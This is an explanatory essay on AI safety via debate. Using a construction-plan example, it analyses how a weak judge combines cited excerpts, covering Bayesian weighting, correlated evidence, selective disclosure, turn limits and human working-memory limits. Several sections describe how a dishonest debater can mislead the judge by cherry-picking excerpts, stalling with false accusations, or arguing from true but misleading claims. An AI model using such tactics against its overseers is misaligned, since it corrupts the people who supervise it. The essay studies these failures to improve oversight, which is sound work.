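# How many cited excerpts a judge can combine into one verdict

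## What does a judge have to do when a flaw shows only across many excerpts?

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence systems whose work people cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and set out its rules. Two systems of roughly equal ability see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems on these verdicts, in the hope that a debater that keeps losing when it lies will stop lying. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

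The judge may be a person or a language model weaker than the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where the debaters' advantage was greater general ability. In many other experiments, the debaters' advantage is that they have read a text the judge has not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes several such studies. It also distinguishes this kind of debate from another technique called debate, in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. That technique has no judge, so the difficulties below do not arise for it in the same form.

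Access matters because the things people most want checked are often too long to read. Irving and colleagues proposed that when a question comes with an enormous image, or an answer runs to a hundred pages, the debaters could reveal small parts of it, provided that the revealed part cannot be a lie. The artifact is the large work under dispute, and an excerpt is a short passage that a debater cites and whose wording the judge can trust. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this arrangement with science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and yellow highlighting showed the judge which words came verbatim from the story. In an average debate between people, the judge saw 3.5% of the text, which would be fourteen pages of a 400-page plan. Everything else the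 judge sees is argument from two debaters, at least one of whom is wrong.

### Three ways for a plan to be wrong

Suppose the artifact is a 400-page construction plan with 1,024 tasks. One debater, the objector, argues that the plan is unsound, and the other defends it. An honest objector can prove many faults with a single excerpt. For example, page 88 might put a load-bearing wall across the only stairwell. A global flaw is a fault of the artifact as a whole that no single excerpt establishes, so the objector needs the judge to combine several excerpts.

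The plan might contain a relational flaw, one that is visible only when several excerpts are read together. According to page 41, the crane leaves the site in week 30. According to page 187, the steel arrives in week 34. Page 212 lists a crane among the things the steel work needs, and the equipment list on page 305 includes only one crane. The steel therefore cannot go up. The flaw depends on all four facts, so a judge who has grasped only three of them can at most suspect it. The fourth fact is also hard to establish from an excerpt, because the equipment list shows that there is no second crane only if the list is complete. The objector can still make the case, because a defender could end the argument by quoting one line of the plan that provides a second crane, and a capable defender who never does so has effectively conceded the point.

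A cumulative flaw rests on many excerpts, each of them weak evidence. Thirteen of the plan's cost estimates are slightly low, including those for concrete and scaffolding, which are a little under the usual price. Any one of these could reflect a good discount, but thirteen together begin to suggest that the whole budget is too low. Unlike the objection about the crane, this one comes in degrees, so a judge who follows only eight of the thirteen estimates still has some evidence that the budget is too low.

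A frequency claim is about how often something occurs across the whole artifact. For example, the objector says that a third of the plan's tasks, about 341, have no owner, and cites ten of them. The ten excerpts prove only that those ten tasks, less than one per cent of the plan, have no owner. The objector could have cited the same ten if they were the only ones. Each additional excerpt adds only a little support. Irving and colleagues noted a related difficulty with statistical claims, which a debate can settle only by splitting the data into smaller and smaller sets that the judge must be able to tell apart.

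### Four tasks for the judge

To rule correctly on an objection that depends on many excerpts, the judge must understand each excerpt, consider them all together, weigh each one appropriately, and decide whether the debater chose them fairly. A judge who fails at any one of these can reach the wrong verdict.

Taking in an excerpt means reading it and understanding how it bears on the plan. A judge who skims past page 41, or mistakes week 30 for the date the crane arrives, cannot reach the crane objection, however well they combine the excerpts. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people that had ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 38% of them the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. There were only about two dozen such debates, so the figure is rough. Small error rates also compound across excerpts. If a judge understands each excerpt correctly nine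 times in ten, and the errors are independent, the judge will understand all four facts about the crane only about two times in three. Misreading one of the cost estimates matters less, since the judge still has twelve others.

The judge needs to have all the excerpts available at once to see how they relate. A judge who understood every line can still fail by forgetting page 41 by the time the debate gets to page 305. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is still powerful, just as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move and then look at the final score. They suspected that real people with this limit might do worse. The crane is a small example of why, since any three of its four facts describe a plan that works. A judge who can consider only three facts at once will never see the conflict unless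 somebody first merges two of them into one, such as "no crane on the site after week 30". Michael and colleagues gave their judges a simpler aid, a panel beside the transcript that listed the quotations in story order, so that the judges could see how they fitted together.

An honest debater can lose even when the judge reasons perfectly, if the judge will consider only a limited number of facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019) show this in a simple mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* The debaters take turns revealing facts and cannot lie about them. The judge draws every inference correctly but considers only 2*N* facts, *N* from each side. If the true answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, the honest debater can reveal all of them and win. If it depends on *N* + 1, the verdict can in the worst case be as wrong as the scale allows. One of their bad cases, like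 the crane example, involves a claim that is true only if every one of *K* facts holds. The honest side must reveal all *K*, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. In the crane example, the objector needs four turns to prove that the steel will never go up.

The model is more restrictive than a real debate in allowing debaters to state only bare facts. Kovařík and Carey expected that letting debaters make broader claims, which the opponent could then challenge, would often save time. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a more recent paper, measures the judge's work by the number of bits of the transcript inspected and proves that this number can be very small.

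*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the amount a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input size, for any question that a debate of manageable length can decide.

Weight matters most for the cost estimates. A judge who sees all thirteen might dismiss them because each has an innocent explanation, or might treat each hint as separate proof. Redundancy, the overlap between pieces of evidence, makes the second error easy. Suppose the objector found every estimate low by comparing it with the same supplier's price list. All thirteen comparisons would fail if that supplier is expensive, so together they count for little more than one.

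The rules of debate can mislead the judge here. Irving and colleagues want refuting one of the opponent's points to be enough to win, because only then can a short exchange replace a search through a huge tree of possible arguments. This rule works for the crane, since producing a second crane answers the whole objection. But a defender who explains away the scaffolding estimate in the budget still has twelve other estimates to answer. Irving and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it. They also warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that it would take experiments to show whether such debates work.

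Finally, the judge has to consider whether the debater chose the excerpts fairly. Even if every excerpt is genuine and the judge has understood and remembered them all, the conclusion may be false. A plan with several hundred cost estimates will contain thirteen low ones by chance, and an objector who looks for them will find them. Selection matters most for the frequency claim, because what the ten tasks show about frequency depends almost entirely on how the debater picked them. Kovařík and Carey's otherwise perfect judge ignores that debaters select their evidence strategically. A judge who did the same with the ownerless tasks would treat a hand-picked list as a representative sample.

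The other debater is the natural check, since they can cite the estimates that run high. Michael and colleagues also had judges question a single expert with no opponent, and in 52% of the wrong verdicts from those sessions, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. But in 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest side had not presented important evidence when it was needed. The dishonest side can also mislead without hiding anything. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on experiments in which people debated physics problems. Some arguments used only true claims but had a misleading overall implication, and the rules still required the honest debater to contest one of the claims. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let debaters challenge the inference too, as a further question about which answer the claims support.

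### Barnes's comment on text debates

Irving and colleagues had already listed combining different lines of evidence among their reasons to worry. They thought one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. This works when the considerations simply add up, but they were unsure about other cases. Four years later, Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with people at OpenAI, made a sharper statement about texts in particular. She was commenting on *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), which reported that a single round of written arguments had not helped people answer questions about long texts under a time limit.

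One difficulty Barnes raised was evidence spread over many quotes that each provide only a little. She wrote that the honest debater then needs decent estimates of how much each quote is worth to split the argument into claims, such as that ten quotes weakly support position A and that their evidence is "additive rather than redundant". For the construction plan, the objector would have to state how much each of the thirteen estimates should count and argue that they are low for separate reasons. The defender can contest either claim, which lets the debate continue, but the judge still has a hard question to decide. Whether the estimates are independent depends on how they relate to one another, and there may be no line in the 400 pages that shows it.

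Barnes's main reason for doubt was instead that debaters could not always explain their own readings. In her own team's debates about a short story, they often disputed whether the text carried some implied meaning, and they did not really know why they believed that it did or did not. They had expectations about what such a text might be saying and had adjusted them in response to style and word choice, but they could not justify them in a debate. People cannot always tell which words moved them, so a debater may be right and have no excerpts to offer. Barnes guessed that the problem for Bowman's group was different, and came from the shallowness of a one-round debate.

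She had made the point more broadly a year earlier, in an interview with Filan (2021). She said that debate suits knowledge that comes as explicit steps, and that it is at best very inefficient for a rule of thumb that has just worked on every past case, because the judge could check it only by going through those cases. Barnes and Christiano make the point about experts, who are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A site manager who feels that a schedule is too tight may well be such an expert. Being able to hold more excerpts would help a judge with the thirteen estimates but not with the site manager's hunch.

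In a separate comment on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano wrote that he strongly suspected multi-turn debates could handle questions like those in Bowman's study. He thought it would be significant news about debate, or about human reasoning, if they could not. In his reply to Barnes, Bowman was resigned to debate failing in at least some non-trivial cases, but he wanted to know whether it fails gracefully, with every outcome either correct or a draw. By that standard, a judge who has lost track of page 41 should return no verdict on the crane rather than pass the plan, which would be dangerous.

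## How many excerpts would an ideal judge need?

A judge who sees thirteen low estimates of cost and still trusts the budget may be reasoning badly, or may be right that thirteen weak hints are not enough. To tell which, we need to know how far the same excerpts would move a judge who made no mistakes. We can calculate this with probability theory once we assign numbers to the excerpts, and even invented numbers show what makes an ideal judge need more excerpts.

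### Adding up weak evidence

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of an excerpt is how many times more probable that excerpt is if the claim is true than if it is false, and each excerpt multiplies the odds by its ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

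The prior odds are what the judge believed before the debate, and the posterior odds are what the judge should believe after *n* excerpts with ratios *L*₁ to *L*ₙ.

This is Bayes' theorem, which Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, called the factor principle. (The paper dates from the Second World War, and the typeset edition from 2015.) In Turing's example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds that a given dead man did are 1 to 4. This man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and he slept on the ground floor. Using invented statistics, Turing gave these facts ratios of about 2.7, 2.4 and 10. Their product is 64, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 16 to 1. Turing added that the ratios can be multiplied only if the three facts are independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who did not.

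Now suppose the judge of the construction plan starts out 10% sure that the budget is too low, and each low estimate has a ratio of 1.5. This ratio is right if 60% of the estimates in an underfunded plan come out low, against 40% in a sound one. An ideal judge should be 46% sure after five such excerpts and 56% sure after six, so it needs six to think the objection more likely true than false. It should be just under 94% sure after twelve and over 95% sure after thirteen, so it needs thirteen to be fairly certain.

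The number depends heavily on how strong the excerpts are. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, five would raise the judge's confidence from 10% to above 95%. If each has a ratio of 1.1, the same change would take 54 excerpts, which is more than most debates could show a judge.

Turing worked with logarithms so that he could add up evidence instead of multiplying long strings of factors. His unit was the deciban, and ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. One low estimate is worth about 1.8 decibans, and moving from 10% to 95% takes a little over 22. Suppose a judge underrates evidence by giving every excerpt half its proper logarithmic weight, and so multiplies the odds by 1.22 each time instead of 1.5. This judge needs 26 excerpts to pass 95%, and is only 61% sure after thirteen. The judge's behaviour would not look odd from outside, since every excerpt moves the belief in the right direction.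 Half is only an illustration, and experimenters have had to measure the weights that language models actually give.

Turing also pointed out a weakness in calculations of this kind. In another example, three messages in a new cipher all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places. He worked out odds of about 60 to 1 that this was a rule of the cipher, then called the argument to some extent fallacious because it compared the rule only with pure chance. The letters might be fixed for that day only, for instance. The ratio of 1.5 has the same weakness, because it compares an underfunded plan only with a sound one whose estimates vary at random. A builder with a bulk discount would also produce a long run of low estimates. If such builders are common, the true ratio is smaller than 1.5, and a defender who mentions them makes a fair point.

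### Evidence that overlaps

A single discount would affect many of the estimates at once, which breaks Turing's condition of independence. There is a standard formula for how much this costs. If *n* signals are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, then together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent signals. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For independent signals the variance shrinks in proportion to their number. For correlated ones it is larger by the factor 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because errors that run in the same direction do not cancel. The formula gives the number of independent signals whose average would be just as noisy.

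Even at a modest correlation of 0.2, the thirteen estimates count as only about 3.8 independent ones. The combined ratio falls from about 195 to 4.7, so the judge who started at 10% should end near 34%, even if the objector who read out all thirteen is honest.

Adding more low estimates would not make the objection more likely true than false either. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, which is five at this correlation, and five independent hints leave the judge at 46%. The judge can get past 95% only if the correlation is below about 0.08, and even at 0.05 the objector needs 33 excerpts instead of thirteen.

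| Excerpts, each with a ratio of 1.5 | Independent, full weight | Independent, half weight | Correlation of 0.2, correctly weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 17% | 21% |
| 6 | 56% | 27% | 27% |
| 13 | 96% | 61% | 34% |
| 26 | over 99.9% | 96% | 39% |

After six excerpts, the judge who gives half weight and the judge who allows for overlap are equally confident. With more excerpts, the first will eventually be convinced but the second will not. Someone watching a single short debate therefore could not tell whether a judge was being too cautious or sensibly allowing for redundancy, which people often neglect to do.

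Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low". Recent measurements on panels of language models that vote on the right answer suggest that sources that look separate can easily overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten such judges, built from five models with two prompt styles each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39, with the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. The first five models already supplied about nine tenths of that. These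 studies measured votes, not excerpts, but thirteen estimates that one team drew up for one plan could easily overlap as much.

The formula assumes that every pair of signals is equally correlated and weights all signals equally, which may not suit a real list of excerpts. Suppose ten of the thirteen estimates look low only because the objector compared them all with one expensive price list, while the other three are independent. The average correlation between pairs is then 0.58, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.6. But a judge who noticed the price list would count the ten as one and add the other three, for a total of four. Hossain and colleagues warn that the ceiling of 1/*r* does not hold for every pattern of correlation, and that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote is right.

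Converting an effective number to odds, as when the thirteen estimates become 3.8 factors of 1.5, is exact if the errors are normally distributed and equally large. It is an approximation for hints that are simply present or absent, so the 34% figure is rough. It is still far from 96%, and the whole difference comes from *r*, the point that Barnes said an honest debater would have to argue.

### When every excerpt has to be understood

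Reading errors compound in the crane example because the judge needs all four facts. If the judge has a 0.95 probability of understanding each excerpt correctly, and mistakes are independent, the chance of understanding all four is 0.95⁴, or 81%. For an objection that needs thirteen facts, the chance falls to 51%. To raise it to 81%, the judge would have to understand each fact with a probability of about 0.984, which means making about a third as many mistakes.

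The cumulative case is barely weaker, since twelve of the thirteen cost estimates still support a belief of almost 94%. So a judge might answer the budget question well and the crane question badly, even after reading the excerpts for both with equal care.

Correlated evidence weakens a cumulative objection, but correlated mistakes by the judge help a relational one, because they raise the chance that the judge reads every excerpt correctly. If mistakes cluster, because a tired judge misreads several excerpts and a fresh one misreads none, the chance of getting all thirteen right is higher than 51%. If a judge understands either everything or nothing, it is 95%.

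### Hand-picked excerpts

The ratio of 1.5 for a low cost estimate holds only if nobody picked the estimate because it was low. If the plan contains 300 estimates, then at the rates given above about 120 will be low in a sound plan and about 180 in an underfunded one, and an objector could pick thirteen from either. A list that would be available whichever side is right has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a judge who started at 10% should stay at about 10% after reading it. The 96% was correct only for a case like thirteen estimates drawn at random that all turned out low.

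Rarer faults give a less extreme result. Suppose that 1% of tasks in a sound plan look faulty out of context, though each has an innocent explanation, and that the rate in an unsound plan is 2%. Among 1,024 tasks, a sound plan will have about ten that look faulty, and it will have thirteen or more roughly 23% of the time. An unsound plan will have thirteen or more 97% of the time. An objector who says only "I found at least these thirteen" therefore gives evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.2, which should raise the judge's probability that the plan is unsound from 10% to about 32%. An ideal judge may therefore be right to discount a long list of faults even when every quotation is real, and an honest objector with nothing more to say will lose.

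The objector can add a comparison rate, because thirteen faults mean little until the judge knows how many a sound plan of this size would have. If the rate were one faulty task in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, a sound plan would have thirteen or more faults less than one time in a billion, and the same list would be overwhelming evidence against the plan.

The objector can also explain how the excerpts were found. Suppose again that the rates are 1% and 2%. If the objector checked all 1,024 tasks and found only these thirteen faults, the list favours the defender by about 3.5 to 1, since thirteen is closer to the ten expected in a sound plan than to the twenty expected in a bad one. The judge's probability that the plan is unsound should fall from 10% to about 3%. If the full search found 21 faults, the list favours the objector by about 80 to 1, and that probability should rise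 to 90%. Four faults in a hundred randomly chosen tasks favour the objector by about 6 to 1, so they are better evidence than thirteen that an objector picked from the whole plan without saying how many more there were.

Economists have studied this situation as a game between a sender, who holds genuine evidence and wants to persuade, and a receiver, who must decide. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models a sender who sees *N* signals and may show at most *K* of them. In the equilibrium it studies, the sender shows the *K* most favourable signals. If *K* stays fixed while *N* becomes very large, the receiver's decision ends up unrelated to the truth, even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows both numbers. At smaller values of *N*, an increase can help, because the sender has more signals to choose from, both to convey the truth and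 to hide it.

Farina and colleagues then ran the game with people. Senders could show one or three signals from a pool of up to fifty. Receivers became more sceptical of the same message as the pool grew, but not sceptical enough, so their guesses were still too favourable to the sender. A minority of senders refused to show flattering signals when the truth was unflattering, which made the messages more informative than the theory predicts. We can't count on a debater trained to win to do the same.

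The game has only one sender, so nobody can show the signals that sender left out. A debate has an opponent who can, which should help a good deal. But the pool is also enormous, with perhaps a dozen quotations drawn from 400 pages. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, identify a similar danger in court, where hard evidence can mislead if the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value. A debater who has read the entire plan and offers a hint worth 1.5 fits that description.

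Knowing the size of the search helps a judge detect omitted evidence. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who has a large set of data and may withhold any part of it, with no limit on how much to show. If the receiver knows how much data there was, they can detect omissions and learn the truth. If the receiver is unsure, a sender with plenty of data can discard the unfavorable part and pass for an honest sender with less. This hurts the honest sender, because the receiver has to allow for the possibility that data was withheld. As the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data shrinks, the outcome approaches full information.

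That result only partly applies to a debate with a cap on quotations. If a search finds 21 cases, a debater with room for thirteen excerpts cannot prove the count by quoting them all. The debater has to assert it, and the judge has to rely on the opponent, who has also read the plan, to object if it is false. For a debater criticizing the plan, a sentence such as "I checked every task and 21 have this fault" may be more useful than another eight quotations.

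The opponent's objections also need limits. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a court in which each side can withhold evidence but not forge it, and a party may question the other to suggest that it has withheld something. Such questions sometimes expose a deceitful party and sometimes make an honest one look deceitful. On its own, this questioning moves some of the court's errors from one side to the other without reducing them, and it discourages both parties from gathering evidence. For any given evidence, the court does better if the questioned party's counsel may then try to repair the damage. In the debate about the plan, if the defender asks how many tasks the objector checked, the objector should be allowed to reply.

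### When the debate is too short

So far the judge has seen every excerpt that mattered, but in Kovařík and Carey's model, the debate can run out of turns before that happens. Each debater names a numerical answer before revealing any relevant facts, called features. The judge rewards the debater whose answer is closer to what the judge expects given the revealed features. Some questions, like the one about the crane, need as many rounds as there are features.

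Other questions keep the verdict uncertain until the end. Suppose the building site has a single one-lane road, and several instructions scattered through the plan may each reverse the direction of traffic. The final direction depends on whether the number of reversals is odd or even. A judge who thinks each instruction has a 50% chance of being a reversal will still be at exactly 50% after learning all but one of them. If there is one more instruction than either debater has turns, each debater can keep the judge at 50% by saying nothing useful. Both debaters' best answer is then "one half", which is wrong whichever way the traffic goes.

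If the judge instead expects reversals to be rare, the outcome is no better. Each time a debater reveals one, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer, since another reversal seems unlikely. If all the instructions are in fact reversals, the judge becomes nearly certain of the opposite answer with each turn, and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey therefore propose testing a debate by changing the order in which the debaters speak. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the verdicts that the two orders produce.

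A dishonest debater can also win by stalling. Suppose the plan is sound, but a dishonest objector points out that page 120 leaves the site without power in week 12. This looks fatal, so the honest defender has to use a turn to cite page 260, which hires a generator for that week. The objector then raises another seemingly fatal problem that is also solved elsewhere in the plan. Each reply takes a turn the defender could have used to argue for the plan, and a remedy that needs four excerpts to explain takes four turns. If the judge's patience runs out just after a new accusation, the judge decides on the surface impression.

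The model gives more favorable results when the features are independent in the way Turing required. The logarithms of their likelihood ratios then add, the order of speaking makes no difference, and each debater does best by showing the strongest evidence available. If debaters present their strongest points first, the judge can sometimes stop early. For example, a defender whose last point had a ratio of 1.5 and who has three turns left can reduce the odds by a factor of at most about 3.4, which may be too little to change the outcome.

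On the logarithmic scale, the judge's error equals the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have left unshown. When those amounts are similar, the omissions roughly cancel. But if the objector has thirteen independent hints, the defender has none, and each side gets only six turns, the judge reaches 56% when the full evidence supports 96%.

The limit on turns affects frequency claims most. The objector can show ten tasks without an owner, and the defender can show ten with an owner, whether the plan has 341 tasks without an owner or only 34. The judge in the model ignores how the excerpts were selected, so it would treat the evidence as evenly balanced in both cases.

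## How many pieces of information can a person hold and relate at once?

Human judges can reason badly, unlike the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model. People can keep only a limited number of items in mind, and a separate limit applies to how many they can relate in a single step of reasoning. A judge will miss the crane objection if they forget the equipment list, or if they remember all four facts but don't see that they conflict. Notes would make up for the forgetting, but may do little to help a judge see the conflict.

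### From seven items to about four chunks

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep active and use at once. The most famous estimate of its size is seven items, plus or minus two, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. People can usually repeat back about seven items from a list they have just seen or heard, and they can tell apart about six or seven categories of a stimulus such as a tone. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), Miller was unsure whether the similarity between these two limits was more than a coincidence.

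Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and that the real limit is three to five chunks, about four on average. Knowledge or practice can join several items into one chunk, which Cowan defines as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. His example, taken from Miller's work, is the string "fbicbsibmirs". Most people can't repeat twelve separate letters, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS needs to hold only four chunks.

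To measure the limit, an experimenter has to know what each person's chunks are, which in practice means stopping people from forming new ones. Cowan describes several ways to do this, such as flashing up a large array of items so that nobody has time to group them, or having people repeat a single word aloud while a list appears so that they can't rehearse it silently. Other evidence comes from performance, which suddenly becomes much slower or less accurate once people must hold more than four items. People who recall a long list freely also tend to produce it in clusters of about four.

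*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and Cowan in which the apparent limit on memory depended heavily on the method. The lists contained either single words or pairs of words that people had already learned as units. When people could not rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or two. When they could rehearse and had to give the words in strict order, they did equally well with eight single words and with four learned pairs, as if the limit were eight words rather than three chunks.

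The crane facts take up different amounts of memory for different readers. "The crane leaves the site in week 30" contains a machine, an event and a date. A site manager may hold it as one chunk, while a layperson may hold three loosely connected pieces and have little room left for the facts about the steel. Cowan excluded nonsense words from his evidence for a similar reason, because people may store each one as several syllables.

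He also excluded tasks in which people must keep updating what they hold in mind. In one such task, people compare each item in a stream with the item a fixed number of places back, which is difficult even at three places back. A judge weighing a new argument while trying to remember earlier excerpts has a similar job, so even four chunks may be a generous estimate.

### Why people lose things they have just read

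Psychologists have three main explanations for the limit. Memories may decay within seconds unless people refresh them, they may share a resource that is spread more thinly as people try to hold more, or they may interfere with one another rather than fade by themselves. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) tested each explanation against the same findings, including the fall in accuracy as lists grow and the harm done by a distracting task between reading and recall. They concluded that decay is untenable, at least for verbal material. The resource explanation remains viable but has trouble accounting for several findings, and interference fits best, though it has difficulties too.

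Whether memories decay or interfere with one another affects how a debate should be run. If they decayed over time, a judge should hurry. If they interfere with one another, a pause should do little harm, but a defender who spends a turn on other machines and other weeks could make the crane's dates much harder to recall. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments use lists and delays of seconds, while a debate can last an hour.

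Those who favour a limited resource also disagree about what happens to the fifth item. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes two views. In one, people have about four slots and lose whatever does not fit. In the other, people store everything, but less precisely as the number of items grows. An imprecise memory might be good enough for the cost estimates, since the judge needs to know only that most of them were low. But a judge who remembers only that the crane's departure and the steel's arrival both fall "somewhere in the thirties" cannot tell whether they conflict.

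In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people read lists of words of varying length, then tested them on one word chosen at random. Longer lists produced more errors, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that had not been on it. Oberauer concluded that people still remembered the items but had lost the bindings, the temporary links that connect each item to its place.

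Losing the binding between events and dates could reverse the judge's verdict on the crane. Suppose the judge remembers that the debate mentioned a crane, a steel delivery, week 30 and week 34, but swaps the dates. The judge would then believe that the steel arrives in week 30 and the crane leaves in week 34. That would give the builders four weeks to put the steel up, so the judge would find nothing wrong with the plan.

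### Relating several things in one step

Remembering things is different from reasoning with them. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) illustrates this with the sum of 79 and 86. Someone who has added 9 and 6 must store part of the result while adding the other digits, but the addition itself uses the numbers to reach an answer. Storing and reasoning interfere with each other less than one might expect, so the number of items remembered is a poor measure of how hard a piece of reasoning is.

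Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring a task by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together in its hardest step. If your choice of restaurant depends only on how much money you have, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much of your money you are willing to spend, there are three. If hunger also makes you extravagant, but only when you are not really poor, there are four. Adding more steps does not raise relational complexity if each step is easy, as in counting the peas in a box.

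Earlier research suggests that adults can process one relation among about four variables at a time. This is a soft limit, since estimates vary. In one survey, 30 academics and graduate students, all used to interpreting statistics, reported the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

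Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science. Each problem showed bar graphs of invented results about an everyday topic, and participants had to complete a description so that it matched the graphs. They were experienced with this type of data. A simple problem might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A harder one would add that the difference between carrot and chocolate is larger when the cakes have icing.

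The researchers chose interactions because people cannot easily split them up. The effect of icing in the last example is an effect on a difference between two differences, so the reader cannot understand it without first taking in those differences. To separate complexity from quantity, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with two two-way interactions that together had the same number of bars and about as many words. Every variable had two values.

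Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. They also became less confident as the problems got harder. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, quotes participants who said after the harder problems that they "kept losing information" or had lost track. Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

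The count of four depends partly on a convention. Halford, Wilson and Phillips had counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction relates four things. The 2005 study treated the difference between a pair of bars as one unit and counted a four-way interaction as four, which the earlier convention would count as five. Participants were already doing worse on four-way interactions, so it would be rash to assume that people can handle four comfortably.

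Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, used a similar interaction task with 88 participants and got a similar pattern:

| What participants had to relate | Participants with both answers right |
|---|---|
| Two relations of two variables each | 75 (85%) |
| One relation of three variables | 65 (74%) |
| Two relations of three variables each | 63 (72%) |
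| One relation of four variables | 50 (57%) |

Two three-variable relations were hardly harder for participants than one. But thirteen fewer participants succeeded with a single four-variable relation than with two three-variable relations. The number of variables they had to consider together hurt their performance much more than the total amount of material.

The limit on holding items and the limit on relating them may have a common source. To understand that a mountain is larger than a molehill, you have to bind "mountain" to the role of the larger thing and "molehill" to the role of the smaller one. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* uses this example to connect Oberauer's account of binding with relational complexity. A relation among more variables has more roles to fill, so it needs more bindings at once. If the two limits do share this source, the judge who swaps the crane's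 dates and the one who cannot see the conflict both fail because they cannot hold enough bindings at once. The question is still open, and Cowan lists separate limits for storage and processing among the views competing with his own.

### Taking the crane objection in steps

People can understand things with more than four parts, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe two ways they do it. In segmentation, people split a task into steps that are each within the limit and do them one at a time. In conceptual chunking, they merge several variables into one. For example, speed relates distance to time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number.

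A judge can handle the crane objection with both. The judge first joins two facts, that the crane leaves in week 30 (page 41) and that it is the only crane (page 305), and concludes that the site has no crane after week 30. The judge then joins two more, that the steel arrives in week 34 (page 187) and that the steel work needs a crane (page 212), and concludes that the plan needs a crane in week 34 or later. These conclusions contradict each other. The judge never has to join more than two statements at a time, or hold more than three, when keeping the first conclusion in mind alongside the two facts that produce the second.

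Each additional step adds another chance of error. Suppose the judge understands each of the four facts with a probability of 0.95 and draws each of the three inferences correctly with the same probability, all independently. The chance of understanding all four facts is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and the chance of also drawing all three inferences correctly is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Splitting the task into steps is still worthwhile if the judge's chance of relating all four facts correctly at once is below 0.95³, or about 86%.

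Someone also has to work out how to break the task into steps. Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle becomes easy once you see that the day before yesterday was Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Most of the effort goes into working out how to divide the first clause. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue that people cannot devise a step-by-step method for a task whose structure is too complex for them to represent, and that they need someone to teach them one. In a debate, the objector has read the plan and can present the pages to the judge in the right pairs.

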